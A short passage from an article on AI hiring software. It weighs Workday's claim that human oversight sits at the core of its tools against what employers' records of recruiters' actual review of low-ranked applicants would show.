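Firms can also use human review to argue that they aren't liable. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its tools have human oversight "at their core". Employers' records could show whether this is true. Workday's account would be convincing if recruiters regularly opened applications that the software had ranked low and interviewed some of those applicants, but if they almost never opened them, the software made the decision.
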